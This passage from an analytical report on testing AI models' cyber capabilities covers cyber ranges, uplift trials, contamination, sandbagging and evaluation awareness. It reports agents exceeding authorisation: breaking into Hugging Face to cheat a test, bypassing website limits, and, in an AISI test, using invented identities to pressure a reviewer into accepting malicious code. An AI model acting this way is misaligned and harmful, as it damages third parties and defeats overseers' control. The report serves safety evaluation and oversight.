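That calculation covers only the model's own behaviour. On Fable 5.1, the public version, Anthropic also screens conversations with separate classifiers, which block some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution". When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it admitted that false alarms would frustrate some users. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. An evaluator who wants to know what defenders experience has to test the whole product, including the classifiers.

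Anthropic bases one of its restrictions on typical use. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the classifiers block it from doing so in compiled programs, the form in which users receive software. Attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version. The rule is sensible but crude. Some defenders also have to check products whose source code they can't see, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else.

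The alternative is to check the user instead of the request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals looser restrictions, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that the program would soon include Mythos 5.1. Google went further the next month and gave a select group of defenders its new model first, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Vetting gives a developer better evidence of intent than the wording of a request. It also makes refusal scores less relevant for these users, because the main protection is then the developer's control over who gets access and how they use it.

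## Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack

A real intrusion can take dozens of steps, and a working exploit gets the attacker past only one obstacle. The attacker usually chooses each step based on what the last one revealed. Asking a model to write single programs doesn't show whether it could do this, so evaluators now mostly test agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act, see the result and decide what to do next.

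### Why evaluators test agents

The agent that Google DeepMind used to test Gemini 3 Pro is fairly typical. It could run commands on a computer, write and run Python scripts, and search the web. The software around it prompted it to think about its plan and change the plan when necessary. An agent like this can recover from many of the faults that make a model's malicious code fail on the first try. For example, if a script calls a library that doesn't exist, the agent sees the error message and rewrites the script.

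Long attacks are still much harder than short ones. If an attack takes 32 steps and one mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). At 95% per step it will finish about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump when evaluators count only completed attacks. Real agents can retry a failed step, which improves their chances, but each retry on a defended network risks detection.

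### The ladder of tests

Evaluators use four main kinds of test, listed here roughly from the least to the most realistic.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a pass means | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | It has one particular skill | The links between steps, and any defenders |
| Known flaw | Write an exploit for a flaw that someone has already described | It could help attack systems whose owners haven't installed the fix | Finding the flaw and reaching the target |
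| Unknown flaw | Find a new flaw in real software and exploit it | It could help attack systems that are fully up to date | The rest of the attack, and sometimes part of the target's protection |
| Simulated network, or "cyber range" | Get from a starting point to control of a network | It can combine its skills into an attack without human help | Usually real users, and staff who watch and respond |

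Capture-the-flag puzzles are safe and inexpensive to run, and a program can score them by checking whether the model retrieved the flag. But designers make sure each puzzle has a solution, while a real attacker has to decide whether a way in exists and when to give up looking.

The best models have now solved most of these puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, sorts its puzzles by difficulty. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved puzzles at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

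AISI also uses short tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or just under a threefold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI warns that time horizons are inexact because models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard.

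### Google DeepMind's two sets of challenges

Google DeepMind's November 2025 results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the kind of test. The company used two sets of challenges, both developed with an outside firm.

The first set has 50 puzzles, 12 of them hard enough for a professional. Each covers a single task that tends to hold attackers back, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts and counted both because they decided the model could probably have solved them properly. That's the right choice for a safety test. Without those two, the score would still have risen from 6 to 9. The company gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each puzzle and counted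 it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the score doesn't measure how reliably a model can solve the puzzles.

The second set has 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. In one, an agent might have to survey the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind the target and then exploit another flaw. Together the challenges cover all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

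Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Outside testers similarly found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as using a standard tool or doing basic reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but struggled with hard tasks.

A score of 0 out of 13 does not rule out the uplift that Google DeepMind's threshold concerns, because a model can help an attacker without finishing an attack. A model that completed four out of five stages every time would get the same score, yet a skilled criminal could do the fifth stage by hand and save most of the work. Google DeepMind could address this by publishing how many stages the model completed in each challenge.

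Gemini 4 Argon followed in October 2026 and reportedly completed 12 out of 12 simulated attacks. This figure is unconfirmed and hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from. If it refers to the 12 hard puzzles in the first set, Gemini 4 Argon solved one more than Gemini 3 Pro. If it refers to whole attacks, Google's models went from completing none to completing all of them in eleven months.

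Later that month Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.2% on the SEC-bench Pro benchmark, and Google says it beats its rivals on vulnerability benchmarks. An attack takes more than skill at handling individual flaws, so these results don't settle the question about Argon either.

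### Known flaws and unknown ones

Once a software maker announces a flaw and publishes a fix, an attacker who can quickly write an exploit can break into any system whose owner hasn't yet installed the fix. ExploitBench tests this ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a measure of whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given the vulnerability.

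GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained the answers (contamination), so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

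Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI could separate the two causes by having experts rate the difficulty of both sets. A score of 39% is still worrying, since many organisations take months to install fixes. During the test, the model found two previously unreported flaws in V8 and used them in an exploit.

#### Searching real software

Contamination is much less of a problem if nobody knows the answer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models get real, current software and hardware and a goal that testers can check, such as running a command on the target. Irregular plants no flaws. In some challenges the model must find a new vulnerability, and in others it must exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older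 GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The difficulty predictions therefore don't seem very accurate, so I put more weight on the overall rise from 34 to 86.

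The successes vary a lot in how dangerous they are. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database program. Anyone with network access to the server could use the flaw to run commands on it. Astra also took control of a process in a common browser, but the testers had turned off the sandbox, a barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second exploit to get through that barrier on an ordinary user's computer. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

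In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

Both findings can be true, because the targets were different and the experts may have directed the model better. The amount of direction matters because one of OpenAI's two definitions of the Critical level requires a model to develop such exploits without human intervention. The announcement doesn't explain how much the experts contributed.

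#### Whether models have become better at finding flaws

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but a less clear gain in its ability to find them.

Finding flaws is harder to measure than exploiting them, because the number a model finds depends on how long it searches, which programs it searches, and how many people check its reports. A developer that spends a month searching with a new model will find many flaws, but it won't know how many the old model would have found with the same effort. When a model finds nothing, testers also can't be sure there was anything to find.

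Evidence since June points more clearly towards a real gain. Irregular gave both OpenAI models the same challenges, and Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that its predecessor had missed. Defenders are finding more flaws too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI has helped people find and fix flaws faster. Many of those flaws may have been little use to attackers, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of the danger.

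### Simulated networks

AISI builds its cyber ranges from simulated machines, services and vulnerabilities. Until recently, it arranged these into a chain of steps, so that a model that completed every step would reach the goal. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance of a company's network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

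In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the machinery, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

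A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges a few weeks later. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because with so few attempts the 95% intervals are wide and overlap (about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%). The Cooling Tower results matter more, because no model had completed that range before.

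OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks models increasingly gain such abilities as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. If that's right, a developer can't prevent its models from gaining these abilities just by not training them to hack.

These ranges had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own, once somebody had given it access.

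### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and advice from the NCSC. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which a model must recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section of a company network. The network also has separate sections for ordinary business and management. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs protective software on its machines, and has a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on one computer connected to the network, with no login details and no instructions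 beyond the goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But both Astra models can clearly succeed often, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for less than half the price of its predecessor.

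How the Astra models got in matters at least as much as their score. In AISI's earlier ranges, a model could succeed by recognising a series of familiar weaknesses. Here the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which a model can also receive for devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

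The test also had several features that made it easier than a real attack:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start. They still had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protection for stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
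- The software lacked the most recent security fixes.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.

AISI also tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure capability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do.

Some other differences from real life could make the task easier or harder. The network is small and has no cloud services, employees or forgotten old machines. An attacker has less to search, but also has no one to trick and fewer neglected systems to exploit.

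AISI tested only OpenAI's models and plans to test other developers' later. No comparable result exists yet for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, so Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that Astra also leads Anthropic's models.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

An agent that can break into a simulated network may also try to attack systems outside it. The breach of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. OpenAI has since added decoy targets to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model attacks the decoys when it can't solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

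AISI got a less reassuring result in September. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets through their software suppliers without permission more often than previous OpenAI models had. The two tests used different situations, and good behaviour in one doesn't guarantee good behaviour in others. During one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

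### Trials with human attackers

All the tests so far measure what a model can do alone, whereas a human-uplift trial measures how much it helps a person. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly divide them into two groups, and give both the same hacking task. One group can use the model, and the other can use only ordinary tools and the internet. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups.

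Suppose 60 beginners are split into two equal groups, and 6 of the 30 without the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 30 with it. The uplift is 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 53 points, so the trial would show that the model helps but not whether it helps a little or a lot. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would require roughly five times as many people.

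The results also depend heavily on who takes part. Researchers can test beginners to see whether the model enables new attackers, and professionals to see whether it saves existing attackers time. For professionals, they should therefore measure how long the work takes as well as whether it succeeds.

Biology offers a useful precedent. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, because answers to written questions may not show what someone can do in a laboratory. In a separate exercise on chemical and biological risks, outside experts found that the model could save trained users time, but that it helped people with less training very little and sometimes hindered them.

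I don't expect the same pattern in hacking. A model can't do lab work by hand, but it can run commands itself, so a beginner with a capable agent may not need to understand its advice. It is therefore worth adding a third condition to cyber trials, in which the model works alone. If beginners with the model do no better than the model alone, their own skill no longer matters, and they are limited mainly by their access to the model and willingness to use it. If professionals with the model do much better than either could alone, tests of autonomous agents miss a large part of the danger.

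AISI did not measure how much the agent could help human attackers on Zero Energy, although it thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results. This is a serious gap, because developers often define their thresholds by how much a model helps attackers (uplift) but then rely mainly on tests of what the model can do alone. In uplift trials, however, volunteers may have only a day or two for a task on which a criminal could spend months, and researchers would have to teach beginners to use a model without its safeguards. Researchers could reduce the second problem by using dummy targets and recruiting security students.

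### From a test score to real damage

The best reason to think that test scores overstate the danger is that the tests lack defenders. Suppose an attack includes ten steps that might set off an alarm, and security staff have a 10% chance of noticing each one. Even if every step works, the attacker has only about a 35% chance of going unnoticed (0.9¹⁰). Models don't seem to be improving much at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of short, separate tasks, GPT-6 Astra reliably solved every kind of network attack and exploit task but succeeded at only 52% of the evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

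Zero Energy ended when the model recovered a password, but a criminal who had broken in would still have to steal or destroy something to do damage. An attack on the scale of NotPetya would also have to spread between companies, which none of these ranges tests.

Real attacks also haven't followed the benchmarks closely. In September, Sanabria (2026) argued in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most cybercrime is much simpler than capture-the-flag puzzles, because criminals want easy money and old flaws still work. He had seen little sign that attackers commonly used AI to create exploits for unknown flaws. In early November, officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

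The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks using AI between September and late November (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models, and exploited only known weaknesses. So AI's first large effect on real attacks seems to have been to make them faster, cheaper and more persistent, which puzzles that test rare technical skills don't measure.

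There is also reason to think that the scores understate the danger, because most organisations are probably easier targets than Zero Energy, which security experts designed and reviewed. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in security tests, mostly by basic means such as using passwords left exposed (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

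Attackers can also improve on the setup that evaluators used. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself significantly understates the risk, because the attacker's software, tools and degree of automation also matter. Booz Allen is a contractor and urges the US to put more effort into AI for cyber offence and defence, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But AISI agrees with the basic point, calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that better software or a bigger budget could raise them.

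Testing one attack at a time also doesn't show what an attacker could do by targeting many networks. At $168 per run, $168,000 would pay for one attempt on each of a thousand networks. If live defenders stopped, say, 99% of these attempts, the attacker would still get into ten networks. The attacker would first need some connection to each network and a way to keep the model's developer from noticing a thousand attacks. With an open model, the attacker wouldn't need to hide from the developer, because people can run these models privately. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability.

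I think the scores probably understate the threat to poorly defended organisations and may overstate it for the best-defended ones. Hospitals, small suppliers and local governments often can't afford staff to watch their networks at night, so at those hours their networks, like AISI's ranges, have no active defenders. In an attack on a power grid or a large bank, a model's ability to stay hidden, which has the least evidence behind it, could matter more than its ability to write exploits.

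The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on both groups, because an attacker could cause enormous losses through one very important target or through thousands of ordinary ones that use the same software. Evaluators could learn most about the first case by adding a professional security team to a range like Zero Energy and recording how long the team takes to find the model. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. For the second case, evaluators could run one model against a hundred differently configured small networks with a fixed budget and count how many it takes over.

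## Checking that the tests show what the model can do

A test score depends on the test as well as the model. A model may fail at something an attacker could get it to do if the test gives it poor tools or too little time. It may also pass without having the skill if the answers are already online. Evaluators therefore have to check for both problems before they compare a score with a threshold.

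### Bringing out a model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that performance varies substantially with the prompts, the tools, the software around the model, the time allowed and the user's expertise. Attackers can improve all of these, so evaluators need to improve them first.

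Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. If a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 40% of the tasks, whatever their difficulty, it will solve about 36. Someone who steals the model and trains it to stop refusing gets the full 60. Turning off the separate filters that screen conversations doesn't solve this, because the model itself may still refuse. Developers therefore test versions without refusal training, or versions they have trained to comply, as Meta and OpenAI did in the phishing and persuasion tests described earlier. But extra training can change a model's other abilities, so it's safest to test the ordinary version too and use the higher score.

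Evaluators can also improve the tools. In its cyber tests, Google DeepMind gives a model up to five chances to correct a command written in the wrong format. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the company added a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and a way to run Python on Windows. It also allowed Gemini 3 Pro more than the 40 steps that other models had.

This makes the result for the new model more trustworthy but, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, makes the comparison with older models less so. The rise from 6 to 11 hard puzzles may be partly due to the new tools. The company accepts this because older models are further from the thresholds, so measuring the new one accurately matters more. That's the right priority, but running one older model with the new tools would show how much of the rise came from the model.

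More computing time also raises a model's score, up to a point. Evaluators can keep increasing it to see where the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the most computing time they allow, as it was when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Evaluators have less freedom in persuasion tests with volunteers, but they can still train a model to choose more persuasive replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

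### How many attempts are enough

A model that usually fails at a task may succeed if it keeps trying. The formula for phishing clicks works here too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, that's 18% in 10 attempts and 98% in 200. An evaluator who stopped after 10 would probably see no successes and report that the model couldn't do the task.

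A model that fails all n attempts at a task may still have a success rate p above zero. The same formula can be used to estimate how high p could be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 2% per attempt | Upper bound on the true rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
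| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 75 | 78% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.5% |

The middle row is included because Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each cyber challenge. If it also had 75 attempts at each of the 13 simulated attacks it never completed, its true success rate on any one of them could still be almost 4%, although its average rate across all 13 would be at most about 0.3%. The company writes that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from more attempts than earlier generations, but this is true only of some older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200.

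Whether a 2% success rate is dangerous depends on the attack. At that rate, one success takes 50 attempts on average, or about $250 if each attempt costs $5. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program can afford that, and nobody will notice the 49 failures. Someone trying to break into a guarded network, or to talk a bank manager into a transfer, may get only one attempt.

Repeated attempts at a task may also not be independent. If a model misunderstands the task in the same way every time, 200 attempts may be little better than one. Later attempts can instead build on earlier ones, as happened in July 2026 when AISI compared two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind, so their results depended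 partly on its work.

### Scores that are too high

A model can score well because the answers were in its training data. People who design or solve hacking puzzles often publish the solutions, and developers train models on text from the web. An agent with a search tool may also look up the answer during the test. The usual check is to write new tasks of similar difficulty and see how far the score falls, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws.

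CSIS reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run doesn't measure the intended skill, but the break-in is stronger evidence of hacking ability than the test could have provided.

Shortcuts are harder to judge. Suppose a puzzle's designer wants the model to exploit a flaw in a login page but forgets to delete a file containing the password. A model that finds the file gets the flag, and the scoring program records a success. Only someone who reads the transcript, which lists the model's commands and their results, will see that the model never exploited the flaw.

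Experts at Google DeepMind examined Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts this way and judged that each had made its puzzle only slightly easier. Real attackers also take the easiest way in, so a model that notices a forgotten password has shown a useful skill. Editing the scoring program would not have shown such a skill, because real targets don't have one.

Transcripts also reveal faults that make scores too low.

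| What the transcript shows | Likely effect on the score | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails, or the test environment returns an error | Too low | Repair it and run the test again |
| The model refuses, or runs out of steps | Too low | Use a version that doesn't refuse, or allow more steps |
| The model gives the answer without working it out | Too high | Write a new task |
| The model uses a weakness the designer left by accident | Perhaps too high | Judge whether it could have solved the task as planned |
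| The model remarks that it is in a test | Unclear | Look for signs that it held back |

Nobody can read every transcript when a model makes dozens of attempts at dozens of tasks. Google DeepMind reads a sample by hand and uses Gemini to speed up the search for problems. It also checks agents' transcripts automatically for 12 kinds of failure, including made-up facts, misused tools and error messages from the environment. These are spot checks, so they can miss a fault that affects only a few tasks.

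### Models that notice the test

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does worse than it could, to avoid looking dangerous. Noticing a test doesn't by itself make a capability score wrong, because a model can know that a capture-the-flag puzzle is artificial and still do its best. Noticing a test is a bigger problem when evaluators are measuring propensity, such as whether a model will lie, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look more honest than it is.

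Google DeepMind looked for both problems in Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area, and its staff also read transcripts from the tests of AI research and misalignment. They found several in which the model clearly recognised that its environment was artificial. In one, it described an instruction to edit its own settings as "likely a test". In another, it detected an impossible time in an email, attributed this to the simulation and continued without mentioning it.

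They found no sandbagging, though one case was hard to judge. In that test, the model had a secret goal and a limit on how often it could look suspicious. It considered whether to "sandbag" by finishing only its ordinary tasks, then decided to pursue the secret goal.

Google DeepMind published examples but not the share of transcripts in which the model showed evaluation awareness, so outsiders can't tell from the examples whether the problem is growing. It described reading transcripts for awareness only in those two areas, not in cyberattacks or manipulation. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the chapter on weapons, but not in the chapters on cyberattacks and manipulation.

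These checks rely on the model writing down what it is thinking. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. That's encouraging, but readable reasoning can still leave things out, including a suspicion that the model is being tested.

Evaluators can also look for signs of underperformance in the scores. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks when the instructions resemble an exam and 70 when they present the same tasks as routine security work. The gap is too large to be chance, and the 70 is the better estimate of its ability. Both tests should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because otherwise the gap might only reflect refusals. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the skill. A model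 that is excellent at programming but strangely poor at exploits should also be examined more closely.

It's best to start checking whether a model recognises oversight before training ends, because a model that learns to do so during training may be more likely to sandbag later. Google DeepMind has begun searching training output for signs of this and found at least one example, in which the model strongly suspected that a long conversation was testing whether it remembered the first instruction.

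Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet.

### Keeping tests away from real people and systems

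Those four cases came from tests built by one outside company, and the breaches by OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models mentioned earlier happened in tests by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had given a fictional target a name that happened to match a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models tried to get into the real domain.

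Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this was a failure to manage a supplier, not four developers losing control of four models. That's a fair description of these breaches, but not of what happened at AISI. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and turned off the developers' cyber filters, because it wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

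AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concluded that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on human vigilance.

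The agent was trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led it to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had what they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

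Anthropic later found problems outside hacking tests too. On 9 October 2026, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. In some cases Claude worked around restrictions, and in others it submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had told each agency. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

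In November, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) described three incidents from October. While the safety company Trajectory Labs was testing the alignment of Gemini agents, the agents probed Epoch AI's real website and impersonated its staff, but they got no private data. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), adds that about 40 agents took part and that Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible task. Agents reached the real site again after the company moved the test to a copy. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had tested without Epoch AI's consent and relied too much on the model's own safeguards. It now recommends fully isolating such tests from the internet, even when the model is already public and the test has nothing to do with hacking.

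Full isolation makes some tests worse, because an agent that can't download a tool or read a manual may look weaker than it is. Before these incidents, Google DeepMind had left out two of seven AI research tasks because they needed the internet. Evaluators can recover much of the realism by copying common tools and documents into the closed environment. AISI is building finer controls on what its simulated networks can reach, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test.

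Monitoring has to happen during the test, because reading transcripts afterwards can't undo an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking seems safer for fast agents, which can do a lot in half an hour, though false alarms will interrupt some legitimate tests.

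### What outside evaluators add

Developers have a commercial interest in reassuring results, and staff who design a test may not see its flaws. Even preparing for outside review can expose mistakes. After the first breaches, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for outside reviewers, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

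Outside testers also bring different methods. Google DeepMind lets its testers choose their own, and they were the ones who found Gemini 3 Pro's tendency towards strategic deception. But they hadn't tested the final version, so outsiders had to rely on the company's judgement that it was not materially more capable than the one tested.

To test a model's abilities well, evaluators need both the version that the developer plans to release and one without refusals or filters. If they test only the public version, they may measure its safeguards instead of its abilities. They also need the model's written reasoning, because without it they can't easily tell a failure from deliberate underperformance. Finally, they need a large computing budget, enough time to build good tools, and permission to publish what they find.

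A developer can still limit a review by deciding what it covers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach of Hugging Face without payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI restricted the review to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore could not examine whether OpenAI had responded properly to earlier warnings.

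When developers rely on the same outside tester, one mistake can affect several of them at once, as Irregular's affected four. Developers would be more likely to catch such errors if a second team checked the environment before any model was tested in it. Publishing more about the tests would also help. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) points out that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to scrutinise. But published tasks can end up in training data, so developers could publish their methods and the tasks they no longer use, and show the current ones only to outside evaluators.

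## Deciding on release and checking the decision afterwards

Once evaluators trust their scores, someone has to decide whether to release the model, without a formula for doing so. A model that solves 11 of 12 hard hacking puzzles but completes none of 13 simulated attacks could be dangerous or fairly harmless. Experts have to judge which is more likely, staff have to work out what protection would be enough, and someone has to approve the result.

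### From test results to approval

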